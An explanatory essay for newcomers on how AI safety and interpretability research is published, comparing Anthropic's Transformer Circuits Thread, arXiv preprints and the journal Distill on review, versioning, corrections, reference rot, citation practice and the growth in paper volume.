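# Lab Web Publications and Fast Preprints in AI Safety: What a Newcomer Can Rely On

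## How AI safety results reach readers

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test whether a model will deceive its users. Others develop training methods, and others work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Many of them work for the companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish fast, and much of their work first appears on the company's website or on arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, rather than in a journal.

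In peer review, other specialists chosen by an editor or conference read a paper before the journal or conference accepts it. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. A lab-hosted publication is a research article on the website of the organisation that did the work. The version of record is the final text that a journal or conference keeps and that other researchers cite.

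A newcomer to AI safety may be an established researcher from another field, such as a neuroscientist who hears that language models have something like a conscious workspace, or a statistician whom a ministry asks whether a safety test means anything. These readers can already assess a paper's statistics, but they are used to journals, where a date, a volume number and an editor's acceptance help show how current and reliable an article is. AI safety publications often lack those cues. A method can go out of use within months while the article that introduced it stays online unchanged. The headline result, meaning the main claim in a paper's title, abstract or announcement, may reach the public before anyone outside the team has tried to find flaws in it.

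### One finding and the ways it could have travelled

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a long article about the company's Claude models. The team reported that a model keeps a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and reason with, alongside much more processing that it cannot report. They found these representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which gives a direction in the model's internal activity for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activity in that direction makes the model more disposed to produce that token, now or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, so this is the kind of paper that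 draws in readers from outside the field.

Gurnee and colleagues could have sent their article to a conference. In machine learning, conferences have the prestige that journals have in other fields, and the big ones (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) each take submissions once a year. Typically, three or four reviewers score a paper without knowing who wrote it, the authors reply, and a decision comes three or four months after the submission deadline. The main text is limited to about nine pages, so Gurnee and colleagues would have had to move nearly all of their article, which has more than ninety figures, into an appendix. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings, and other researchers cite them by conference and year.

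Many authors also post a preprint of the same paper, and it is largely up to them to link it to the published version. IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference, tells its authors to update the preprint after publication, either by replacing it with a citation of the official paper or by uploading the accepted version with a link. If an author forgets, readers who find the preprint see only the draft.

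A journal has an editor in place of the conference committee and usually takes longer. Distill, an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, described its process in unusual detail. An editor first took roughly one to four weeks to judge whether a submission fitted. Outside review then took one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. Editors with a personal stake in a paper had to hand it to someone independent. Distill published the reviews with each article, and readers could report problems afterwards. If an author didn't respond to a serious problem, Distill might note it in the article's margin. Every article had a DOI, a registered identifier that can keep working if the web address changes, and Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists another copy at the Internet Archive.

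### What arXiv checks and what it keeps

Few researchers in the field wait that long to show their work. A preprint usually goes public on arXiv within days of submission.

arXiv does look at what it posts. Hundreds of volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects check that a submission sits in the right category and resembles research: a self-contained paper, with proper sections and references, on a topic of interest to professionals. They may turn away a course project or a research proposal, and they may decline a paper with plagiarised or falsified content. The check is brief, though. According to arXiv's help page *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator who sees no problem simply does nothing, and the paper goes up. The moderators do not act as referees and send authors no comments on the science. A paper's presence on arXiv therefore tells the neuroscientist that the document is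 recognisably a scientific paper, and next to nothing about whether its claim holds. Even the sanction that CERN Courier (2026) reported in July, a year's suspension for authors who post unchecked output from a language model, is aimed at carelessness. An honest mistake in the statistics would pass.

arXiv is far stricter about record-keeping. Each paper gets a permanent number, and any change after its announcement creates a new numbered version beside the old ones. Under the policy in *Submission Version Availability*, nobody may remove a version once it is public. Even a withdrawal only adds a further version, which carries the author's reason in place of the text, and the earlier ones stay readable. Authors cannot so much as edit the comments field without creating a new version, because a silent edit would carry the old date. *To replace an article*, arXiv's instructions to authors,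 makes exceptions only for adding a journal reference, a DOI or a report number.

A scholar can cite exactly the text she read by including the arXiv version number. Without it, the citation leads to the newest version, which can be very different. Titles and author lists may change between versions. When authors split a long paper into shorter ones, arXiv's practice is to replace the long paper with one of the short ones, under the same arXiv number. That number also encodes the year and month of the first posting, so a review article updated every year can look several years old. arXiv asks authors to state in the comments field what they changed, but from the sixth version on, revisions no longer appear in the daily email to subscribers.

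### What the laboratories publish themselves

Gurnee and colleagues published their article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team puts its papers and short notes. The team decides when a text is ready. Anthropic released a plain-language announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on the same day. Other researchers cite articles on the Thread by title, year and web address. Anthropic runs the site, so it can change an article after publication, and no outside body assigns version numbers as arXiv does.

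Before this article appeared, Anthropic invited several outside specialists to comment on it, and it published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The contributors include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of workspace theory that inspired the work. They exchanged comments with Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team several times in late May and early June 2026, while the team was still revising the article, partly in response to their queries. In their first draft, they objected that the team had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into awareness that their theory predicts. The team later found that when the model was given ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity and its later layers switched abruptly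 to one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache still thought ignition had not been fully demonstrated. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

The commentaries and the replication are serious scrutiny, and a journal might not have arranged a replication. The process still differs from peer review in a way that matters for trust, because the company chose the commentators and none of them could stop publication. The title is also stronger than the text supports. In the body, Gurnee and colleagues say they do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture the theory ascribes to the brain, and they warn that some of the lens's readouts make no sense to them.

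Smaller findings go into short notes on the same site. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train to represent a model's activations as a few active features, which they hope are meaningful. A long conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, too many to inspect, so the researchers averaged the model's activity over each message before training the SAE. A Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the new features 77% of the time as a complete description of a message. The new features were less useful for picking one message out of ten, with 74% success against 95% for ordinary features. The team asks readers to treat such results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". The April issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024) used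 the same words.

The request is a fair warning about reliability, but a newcomer who skips the notes will fall behind. Anthropic's April 2024 issue includes a revised method for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the team called a significant improvement on the one in its full-length paper of October 2023. Six months after the paper came out, anyone who wanted to train an SAE the way Anthropic did had to read the informal note.

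The remaining route is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model to report what it tested for and what it found. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with contributions from invited outside testers, and the product's launch date sets the timetable. The developer can revise it later, and researchers cite it by company, model and date. System cards can also contain research methods. The June 2026 note mentions in passing that the team used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant SAE features for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. A statistician who wanted to see how SAEs are used in safety testing would have to know to look in a product's documentation.

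### How a journal gave way to a website

The Transformer Circuits Thread grew out of problems at the journal Distill. Distill's founders had believed that explanations and interactive diagrams were undervalued because institutions did not see them as real publications, and that a peer-reviewed journal could give them that status. Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, though it had published only twelve papers. It also acknowledged a problem with having volunteer editors coach authors, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and then decide whether to accept their work. Some authors had waited through a slow and indecisive review.

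The field's best-known interpretability series began in March 2020 in the journal Distill as a "thread", a collection of short articles on one narrow topic with critical comments from experts in adjacent fields. The topic was circuits, meaning groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable computation. The opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), by Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Shan Carter and colleagues, argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. Much of the later work in the thread examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, piece by piece. Review was lighter than usual for the journal. Earlier contributors decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill told readers to regard the contents as "early stage exploratory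 research".

The thread ran until April 2021. On 2 July that year Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. The editors gave several reasons, including exhaustion. They no longer thought that a journal's name changed many minds, because liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unconvinced. They thought authors were held back by the labour and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that Distill-style articles require. They had also found that coaching authors was incompatible with judging them. Critics saw the editors' own articles as favouritism, though the editors thought these articles were valuable to readers.

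Distill's editors also doubted the value of peer review. They granted that it can filter out bad work, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups engage with each other's criticism. But they questioned how many errors it catches, and suspected that reviewers' effort would do more good on controversial and important papers. They expected most articles to be self-published in the future, and pointed to the researcher David Ha, who had put papers such as *World Models* on standalone websites. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) attributed Distill's closure largely to burnout and noted that no successor had appeared.

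Chris Olah, one of the four people who drafted the hiatus announcement, belongs to Anthropic's interpretability team, which launched its own site in December 2021. The site's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, is dated 22 December. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models, and the team aimed to reverse engineer them into programs that people can understand. The team explains on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, it followed Ha's example and made a website, where it also collected exercises, informal talks and software tools.

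The Transformer Circuits Thread kept Distill's interactive diagrams but had no equivalent of Distill's editor, public reviews or conflict-of-interest rules. Its founding statement left room for collaborations with other institutions, but the site belongs to a single company, and its feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, is described as "Anthropic's Interpretability Research". Distill's editors had foreseen part of this problem. They valued having a neutral venue and thought that giving each paper its own website would preserve that neutrality.

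## What lab-hosted pages record about versions, corrections and review

The Transformer Circuits Thread has no outside editor, so readers depend on what Anthropic's interpretability team chooses to write on the page to learn how tentative a text is, who read it before publication, and whether it has changed since someone cited it.

### What the team has published

The Thread's feed, a machine-readable list of new posts, included 54 items from December 2021 to late July 2026. The table below groups them using Anthropic's one-line description of each. "Other notes and essays" are items that the team describes as a note, an update or a set of opinions. The last group contains software, exercises, recorded talks and two links to posts on Anthropic's alignment blog, a separate site.

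| Year | Full articles | Circuits Updates | Other notes and essays | Tools, talks, exercises, links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| 2025 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| 2026, to July | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

This sorting is rough, and a few of the 2025 articles could as easily count as notes. On the site's front page, Anthropic tagged the earliest items as "paper" or "note", but no item after March 2022 has a tag. The pattern for 2024 is still clear enough. The team published one full article that year, on features it had extracted from the Claude 3 Sonnet model, and twelve notes and essays, which a reader used to other fields might reasonably skip.

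The masthead of a full article, such as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), lists the authors' roles, a contact address and the day of publication. An issue of Circuits Updates has only a month in its title, which can mislead. The August 2024 issue came out on 6 September, and the May 2026 issue on 1 June. In August 2025 Anthropic called the notes "monthly updates", but no issue appeared between late November 2025 and June 2026.

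Someone who starts from the front page may also see an outdated list of publications. An archived copy of that page dated 2 December 2025 lists nothing newer than March 2024, although the feed had announced 27 more items by then. Either the live page was badly out of date or the archive had stored an old copy under a new date. A reader who relied on that copy would have missed more than a year and a half of work.

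### The lab-meeting request

Circuits Updates opens with a short paragraph that ends with the lab-meeting request. In the January 2024 issue, Anthropic first says that the notes may interest researchers already working in the area. Some notes report research on which the team expects to publish more in the coming months. Others make minor points that the team will probably never write a paper about.

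Comparing the notes to a lab meeting, where members of a research group regularly show each other unfinished work, gives a fair idea of how much checking the notes have had. The comparison fits less well for readers from another discipline, who, unlike colleagues at a meeting, don't know the background and can't interrupt. For minor points, the note may remain the best source and the only text a later author can cite to credit the idea.

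The site has made this request since its launch. In December 2021, Anthropic's team posted recorded talks on the page *Transformer Circuit Videos* and asked viewers to treat them like talks on early results at a research group meeting and to take them "with a big grain of salt". The team later added that its first full article had superseded the first couple of videos. The researchers sometimes also state different levels of confidence within an issue. In January 2024, they expressed moderate confidence in their descriptions of the features they found in a small eight-layer model, and compared those descriptions to a biologist's field notes. In the same issue, they presented a list of open problems as off-the-cuff answers.

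Copies of the text do not always include the warning. Anthropic's main website reproduces the paragraph about developing ideas for the May 2023 issue but omits the sentence about the lab meeting.

A passage in the July 2025 issue shows why readers should take the request literally. Anthropic's Sam Zimmerman reviewed five projects that had applied sparse autoencoders to biological models. One had found a feature in a DNA model that responds to viral DNA, including spacers, the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as an immune memory. Zimmerman writes that the feature responds to spacers only when they keep their viral sequences, but in the next sentence he writes that it still responded after researchers had scrambled them. Readers have to check the original paper to learn which claim is right. Two colleagues had edited the piece. According to its footnotes, it covers the papers as they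 stood in December 2024, and at least two have changed since.

It is hard to measure whether later authors respect the label or cite the notes as established findings, because citation databases cover informal web publications poorly. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, tried to match 5,514 references from 50 survey papers on AI against the databases Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and could not classify 32.3% of them. Some were text that the software had garbled. İlter also notes that legitimate references in AI often lead to blogs, technical reports and code repositories that the databases leave out. Anyone counting citations to Circuits Updates would have to go through reference lists by hand.

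### What each kind of publication records

The next table compares the Thread's two main forms with an arXiv preprint and an article in Distill, an example of a journal with an unusually open process.

| | Thread article | Circuits Updates | arXiv preprint | Distill article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | None, only a web address | None, only a web address | arXiv number, plus a version number | DOI |
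| When the text changes | Team edits the page; a box may mark an error | Team edits the page; a line may mark the change | Authors add a numbered version; old ones stay readable | Editors could note an unanswered problem in the margin |
| Review before publication | Readers whom the team invites | Colleagues edit | Moderators check the form and leave the findings alone | Editor and outside reviewers; reviews public |
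| Comments | Some articles have them, at the end | Occasional digest of comments on articles | Authors' own remarks | Readers could report problems |
| Suggested citation | Authors, title, year, web address | None in the April and July 2025 issues | arXiv number | DOI |

Although the Thread has no editor, some of its articles end with a section for comments and replications by other researchers or updates by the authors. The team took the idea from a Distill experiment with discussion articles. Anthropic explained in January 2024 that reviewers of early drafts write some of the comments, which the team publishes with the article. Others arrive much later, when few people are likely to look, so the team began listing new ones in Circuits Updates. Someone who read an article in its first week may therefore have missed the most useful criticism of it.

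A page can also name its invited reviewers and record nothing else about the review. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Anthropic thanks five correspondents for "detailed feedback", but readers can't tell what any of them objected to or whether the team changed anything as a result.

How much code the team shares varies by article. With the 2021 article, it released a set of practice problems and PySvelte, a library for drawing interactive diagrams. The team only described Garcon, the software it used to examine the insides of large models. Outsiders could draw similar diagrams but had to build their own tools to repeat much of the work.

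### How the team marks corrections

The 2021 article, which studies very small transformers, also contains the Thread's most instructive correction. Transformers have components called attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a head in the second layer can build on what a first-layer head has moved. One diagram showed how strongly each second-layer head relied on each first-layer head. After publication, the team found a bug in a software library it had written for this kind of calculation.

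The diagram depended on the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To save time, the library changed the order in which it multiplied the matrices. Changing a product from AB to BA preserves its eigenvalues and its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), but it can change the Frobenius norm, since one product can be zero when the other is not. The team had therefore plotted a different quantity from the one it described. That quantity happened to respond strongly to the pattern that interested the team most, the "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

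Anthropic placed a box headed "Correction" directly above the faulty diagram. At the end of the article, Chris Olah explains the error and shows the original and corrected plots. The main finding still held, but two of the induction heads turned out to also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

This is good practice by journal standards. Readers see the warning before the figure and can compare the two versions. But neither the box nor the explanation has a date. The old caption, with its claim that only one first-layer head matters, is still below the box. The article is still dated 22 December 2021, and the team's suggested citation gives only the year, so it doesn't distinguish the text before the correction from the text after it. The team thanks three readers for reporting typos and broken links but doesn't list what it changed, so smaller repairs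 are harder to trace.

The team marks changes more briefly in its informal notes. The January 2024 issue recommended "ghost grads", a way to revive units in a sparse autoencoder that have stopped responding. The team later added an undated line above that section to tell readers that its views on ghost grads had changed and to refer them to the March issue. The original recommendation is unaltered, including the judgement that the method works significantly better than the previous one. Anyone who had saved the page before the line was added would have no warning. The feed wouldn't have helped, since it listed the March issue only as "a collection of small updates".

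Anthropic edited the April 2025 issue after Neel Nanda told the team about two related papers. The edit, labelled "Edit 5/2/2025", adds a comparison with them, including a new calculation. The issue came out on 29 April, so the date must mean 2 May. The label gives the reason for the change but doesn't show which paragraphs are new.

Sometimes a note qualifies a full article. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which the team published in March 2025, argued that a model refused one request because it recognised a request to make a bomb. Readers could inspect individual features in the paper through sample texts that activated them. In the April issue, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a similar request that the model also refused, and found no features specific to making bombs behind the refusal. They conceded that some features' sample texts seemed to contradict this, but explained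 that the samples were misleading because they came from an open-source dataset with too little variety, while the team had labelled the features using other data. One feature that had seemed to be about making bombs also responded to usernames and computer code containing the word "bomb". The explanation matters to anyone who judges the paper by its published examples, but it is in an appendix to one section of an informal note.

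The July 2025 issue has another kind of follow-up, a reinterpretation. When the team wrote the 2021 article, it could not separate the features that a model packs together in its activations, so it judged what an attention head did from the eigenvalues of certain matrices. Four years later the team had methods for separating features, and Olah restated several of the old ideas in terms of features. He also explained why the eigenvalue test had been reasonable. The 2021 article includes a summary of later research, but the summary stops at February 2023, so a newcomer who starts with the article, as many reading lists would suggest, has to learn of the restatement some other way.

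### Reference rot

Klein and Van de Sompel (2017), in *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting*, distinguish two kinds of reference rot in scholarship that cites web pages. In link rot, the page disappears. In content drift, the address still works but the page has changed so much that it no longer represents what the author cited. The *Mathematical Framework* page still opens at its 2021 address, so the Thread's problem so far is that its pages change.

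The most recent figures on dead links are in Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (April 2026), which summarises an Old Dominion University study. In 2023, the researchers tested 27.3 million web addresses that the Archive had recorded since 1996 and found that about 65% were dead. The Archive has an interest in the subject because it runs the Wayback Machine, the largest public store of old web pages, but the number comes from outside researchers. It covers every kind of page, so it probably overstates the risk for research articles.

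In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2026) studied the online repositories that universities and other research organisations run to keep research available. They listed past and present European repositories, using several registries and archived web pages, then searched CORE, a large collection of scholarly texts, for references to them. More than a fifth of the repositories were dead. About 12,000 scholarly works pointed to some 19,000 locations that no longer worked, and some new papers cited locations that had already gone. Macgregor and Davidson also describe "zombie" repositories, which come back at a new address without redirecting readers from the old one. If universities and other research organisations lose a fifth of their repositories, there's little reason to expect a company's research site to do better over the long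 run.

Dead links may be getting rarer in journals, though the evidence is mixed. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found problems with about 15% of the links to data and methods in scientific papers from 2011, against fewer than 5% in those from 2021, but the older links had had ten more years to break. *The continued problem of URL decay* (2022) makes a fairer comparison by returning to the same health care management journals after 13 years. It found that 36.1% of cited addresses were dead, down from 49.3%.

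All these studies test whether an address responds, so they miss drift, where the page still loads but its content has changed. The best evidence on drift is older. In an account for the London School of Economics, Klein and Van de Sompel reported that 75% of the web content cited in papers from 2012 had changed by August 2015. Macgregor and Davidson cite a similar study of doctoral theses, in which about half the references had drifted and 23% were dead. These rates overstate the damage to any single claim, because a change may not affect the passage an author relied on. But they do suggest that most cited web pages change within three years.

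*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) made reference rot widely known. According to Free Government Information, a site about preserving public documents, the study covered over a million references in nearly 400,000 articles from 1997 to 2012, and one article in five contained references that no longer worked. Many of the early articles cited nothing on the web, so the share was higher among articles that did.

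Journals have weaknesses too. *Measuring data rot* cites a study by Eve of seven million articles, over a quarter of which appeared to be in no archive. Authors also don't always use DOIs. While filtering the references for the 2014 study, Klein (2016), in *Persistent URIs Must Be Used To Be Persistent*, was surprised to find a significant number that linked to a publisher's web page for an article when a DOI would have been safer. Interpretability researchers also do this. The reference file for Anthropic's July 2026 article on a global workspace gives only a web address for the Distill series on circuits.

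### A citation that will still work in five years

Suppose the statistician from the ministry wants to cite the 2021 article for its account of how attention heads combine. The team suggests citing it as Elhage et al., "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", Transformer Circuits Thread, 2021. A reader in 2031 could probably find the article from this citation, but couldn't tell whether the statistician had seen the faulty diagram or the corrected one.

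She should first save a copy of the page in a public archive on the day she reads it. The Columbia Journalism Review advises journalists to decide whether they want a live link, which lets readers explore further, or a frozen copy of what the writer saw. A scholarly citation can give both. Researchers in web archiving have proposed exactly this under the name Robust Links, in which a link records the live address together with an archived copy made at the time of citation. The full reference might then read:

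A reference to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage, N., Nanda, N., Olsson, C. and others, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic, 22 December 2021) can specify the version cited, such as the text as of 7 October 2026, with the correction to the diagram of attention-head composition. It can also include the article's web address and the address of an archived copy, with the date and time the copy was saved.

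The live address should be the one on the Thread, because Anthropic's page for the article on its main website, which has the same date, holds little more than the title and a link. She should open the archived copy before relying on it. Its contents may not match its date, as with the stored front page that stopped at March 2024, and interactive diagrams may not survive archiving. If a claim rests on one figure, it is worth saving an image or PDF of that figure.

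The archive may not have a copy of the page. In a 2007 test that Macgregor and Davidson describe, the Wayback Machine could supply only about 53% of a set of decayed citations. It has improved since, and an author who deliberately saves a copy avoids the main problem, which is that nobody saved the page in time. Identifying the content itself is more careful still. *Signing data citations enables data verification and citation persistence* criticises citing digital material by its location instead of its content. For a saved file, the statistician could record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Most footnotes don't need this, but it may suit a government report whose conclusions depend on one web page.

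A citation to an issue of Circuits Updates needs three further details. Each section has its own authors, so the reference should name both the section and its authors. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton, for example, wrote the one on ghost grads. The reference should also give the exact publication date, which has to come from the feed. Finally, it should state that the text is an informal research note, so that readers who never open the page still see the team's warning.

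İlter's audit of references in AI surveys shows what can go wrong when an arXiv citation omits the version number. In the January 2026 version, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references were "phantoms", meaning that the software could not match them to any existing work. The same arXiv number now leads to a paper called *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a title that casts doubt on the detection method. İlter's own breakdown in the January version already gave reason for doubt, since 737 of the 939 phantoms were real papers whose details the software had garbled while reading the PDFs. The other 202, or 3.7% of all the references, had dead identifiers or no plausible match, and some of those identifiers had simply lost their last characters in the same process. Readers who follow a citation of the 17% figure that gives only the arXiv number will reach a different paper from the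 one cited.

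## How many papers appear, how fast, and how researchers say they cope

In 2025, authors added an average of about 375 computer science papers to arXiv per calendar day, so a newcomer has to choose which ones to read.

### Counting the papers

arXiv's own tally, *Article statistics for 2025*, lists 136,823 new computer science papers. The monthly number ran from 8,432 in January to 13,732 in October. October and May were the busiest months, perhaps because many authors post a manuscript when they submit it to ICLR or NeurIPS, whose deadlines fall around then. The authors of another 15,395 papers filed them mainly under a different subject, such as statistics, and cross-listed them under computer science.

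The number of computer science papers on arXiv is still rising. By 28 January, *Authors and titles for January 2026* listed 10,471, including cross-lists, compared with 9,602 for all of January 2025. *Monthly Submissions* gives arXiv's total across all fields as 2,980,812 papers on 12 March 2026, after more than 34 years. About 4.6% of those are computer science papers from 2025.

These totals include much more than AI. Even the narrower categories are broad. For example, one paper on the January 2026 list uses a genetic algorithm to cut a production line's costs, and its author also filed it under machine learning.

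A blog post by a company, MoClaw, counts arXiv papers in four categories combined, which are artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language (arXiv's name for work on language processing). The total grew from 17,635 papers in 2018 to 114,888 in 2025, or 30.7% a year. At that rate it doubles about every 2.6 years. MoClaw gives 2.3 years because it used a rule of thumb that works poorly at such high rates. The artificial intelligence category grew fastest, from 3,407 papers to 45,131, though some of that may be relabelling, since authors propose their own categories and can list a paper under several. MoClaw also reports 147,565 papers for its latest twelve months, but that figure can't be compared with the yearly totals because MoClaw describes it as covering only three categories.

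Interpretability and post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) don't have their own arXiv categories. Counting papers on them requires searching titles and abstracts, and the count depends on the search terms. The search would also miss work that a laboratory posts only on its own site, such as Anthropic's Circuits Updates.

Conference submissions have grown too. ICLR received 67 in 2013 and 647 in 2017, according to Sutton and Gong (2017). These counts include papers that reviewers later reject. Most conferences don't publish those, but ICLR published the text and reviews of its rejected 2017 submissions.

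### From preprint to publication

Sutton and Gong measured how many papers from 63 selective computing conferences also had a copy on arXiv. They counted a match when an arXiv paper had exactly the same title and at least one matching word in the authors' names. In 2017, 23% of the conference papers had a copy, up from 1% ten years earlier. At ICML, 278 of 427 papers (65%) had one, and authors had posted 204 of these before the conference announced its decisions. After manually checking near misses, Sutton and Gong estimated that their method found 94% of the true matches. They wrote that nobody in deep learning could stay up to date any longer without following arXiv closely.

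More recent figures exist for computer security, which overlaps with AI safety in its work on attacks against models. In *TopVenues*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) found that 29.2% of the 2024 and 2025 papers from the four top-ranked security conferences were on arXiv, a median of five months before publication. A newcomer who waited for the conference version would typically read those papers five months late. That delay matters because a team can replace its recommended training method within six months, as Anthropic's did for sparse autoencoders.

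In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) traced 141,961 computing papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017 and matched about 77% to a publication. For 28.7% of the papers, the arXiv record named a journal or conference or gave a DOI. For another 37.0%, they found a publication with the same title and first author in the databases Crossref and DBLP. They matched a further 11.4% with a language model trained to judge whether two different titles belonged to the same paper. This last step is the weakest, because the model classified only 78% of the test pairs correctly.

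About two thirds of the papers with no publication details in their arXiv record had been published elsewhere. A blank field is therefore weak evidence that a paper failed review or was never submitted for it.

The 77% probably overstates an unreviewed draft's chances of being published. Lin and colleagues counted every paper on arXiv as a preprint, including those uploaded after passing review and being published. The share that got published also fell over the decade, while the yearly number of papers rose more than fivefold.

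Unpublished papers are generally cited less. Their median citation count was 1, against 10 for published papers, and 37.2% had no citations. Some are still cited heavily. The paper that introduced ADADELTA, a method for adjusting the learning rate during training, was never published in a peer-reviewed venue, but it had more than 3,000 citations when Lin and colleagues collected their data in 2019.

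Preprints also reach policymakers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments from 40 AI-related consultations, in which companies, universities, campaign groups and others responded to US federal agencies' proposed rules and requests for information. Language models extracted the sources that the comments cited. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to work that was a preprint on the day the comment was submitted. A preprint cited in ten comments counts ten times. In tests, about a fifth of the citation passages that the models extracted did not match those the researchers had marked by hand.

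The 1,867 citations referred to 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Preprints made up between 26.4% (trade associations) and 51.0% (civil society organisations) of research citations, but the differences between types of commenter were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for organisations that had sent several comments. Organisations' citations of their own research are more relevant to lab-hosted work. Preprints made up 64.1% of these citations for businesses and 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

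Tran and colleagues also compare their 43.5% with a rate of "up to 66%" for computer science preprints, which they credit to Sutton and Gong. But Sutton and Gong measured the share of conference papers with a copy on arXiv. The 66% almost certainly comes from Lin and colleagues, and it covers only papers that kept their titles. Tran and colleagues reasonably suggest that their own rate is lower because recent preprints have had less time to be published, but their study and Lin's also define a preprint differently.

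| Source | Papers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Gong | Papers at selective computing conferences, 2017 | 23% had a copy on arXiv |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Papers at four security conferences, 2024–25 | 29.2% had a copy on arXiv |
| Lin and colleagues | Computing papers first posted on arXiv, 2008–17 | 66% published under the same title, 77% including changed titles |
| Tran and colleagues | Different preprints that commenters on AI rules cited | 43.5% later published |

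### What five hours a week will cover

A newcomer who can spare five hours a week has about 1,300 minutes a month for reading. MoClaw counted 46,004 machine learning papers in 2025, or about 3,800 a month, which would leave her 20 seconds for each. She would do better to follow one subfield. If it produces 200 papers a month, about a twentieth of the machine learning total, she has six and a half minutes per paper. That is enough for an abstract but not a whole paper, assuming an abstract takes a minute and a half and a paper takes an hour. The 200 papers and both reading times are guesses.

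She could also apply a quick filter before she reads any abstracts. If N papers appear in a month and a share s of them passes the filter, the number she can read in full is

(1,300 − 1.5 × s × N) ÷ 60.

Barbieri and colleagues tested one such filter, which selects papers by their authors' publication record, on security preprints. It kept 90% of the preprints that later appeared at the conferences in question, and a preprint that passed was 2.5 times as likely as the average one to appear there. The filter therefore passed 36% of all the preprints (0.9 / 2.5), which would leave 72 abstracts in a subfield with 200 papers a month.

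| How she chooses | Abstracts read | Papers read in full | New papers not read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes papers as they come | 0 | 22 | 89% |
| Reads every abstract, then picks | 200 | 17 | 92% |
| Filters by the authors' record, reads those abstracts, then picks | 72 | 20 | 90% |
| Reads every abstract, after two more years of 30.7% annual growth | 342 | 13 | 96% |

Filtering changes which papers the researcher reads, but hardly changes how many she leaves unread, which is about nine in ten either way. If she filters by the authors' record, she gets through more than a quarter of the papers that pass, and those are the ones most likely to appear at a good conference. However, she will tend to miss first papers by people the field doesn't know yet. A filter that predicts acceptance also doesn't necessarily predict which results are right, and nobody has shown that it would work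 as well for interpretability as for security.

Other signs of quality are weak. Lin and colleagues found that 79.7% of the preprints with public code had reached a peer-reviewed venue, only slightly above the rate of about 77% for all their preprints. They called the 79.7% figure strong evidence that sharing code goes with acceptance. Published papers also had longer introductions and more references, a median of 30 against 23, but that difference is too small to help anyone choose between papers.

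An hour per paper is optimistic for someone from another discipline. If each takes three hours, she can finish seven a month, or five or six if she also reads all the abstracts. Gurnee and colleagues' article on the global workspace could take her a week or two.

The last row of the table assumes that the subfield grows as fast as MoClaw's four categories have. At that rate, the abstracts alone would take up all five hours a week in about five and a half years. By then she would presumably have stopped reading them all and would be relying on a selection from a colleague, a survey article or a search engine.

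### arXiv's tighter rules

The growth has also strained arXiv. In October 2025, it stopped accepting computer science survey articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, though The Decoder reported that arXiv described this as something it had always been entitled to do. On 1 July 2026, arXiv left Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit organisation.

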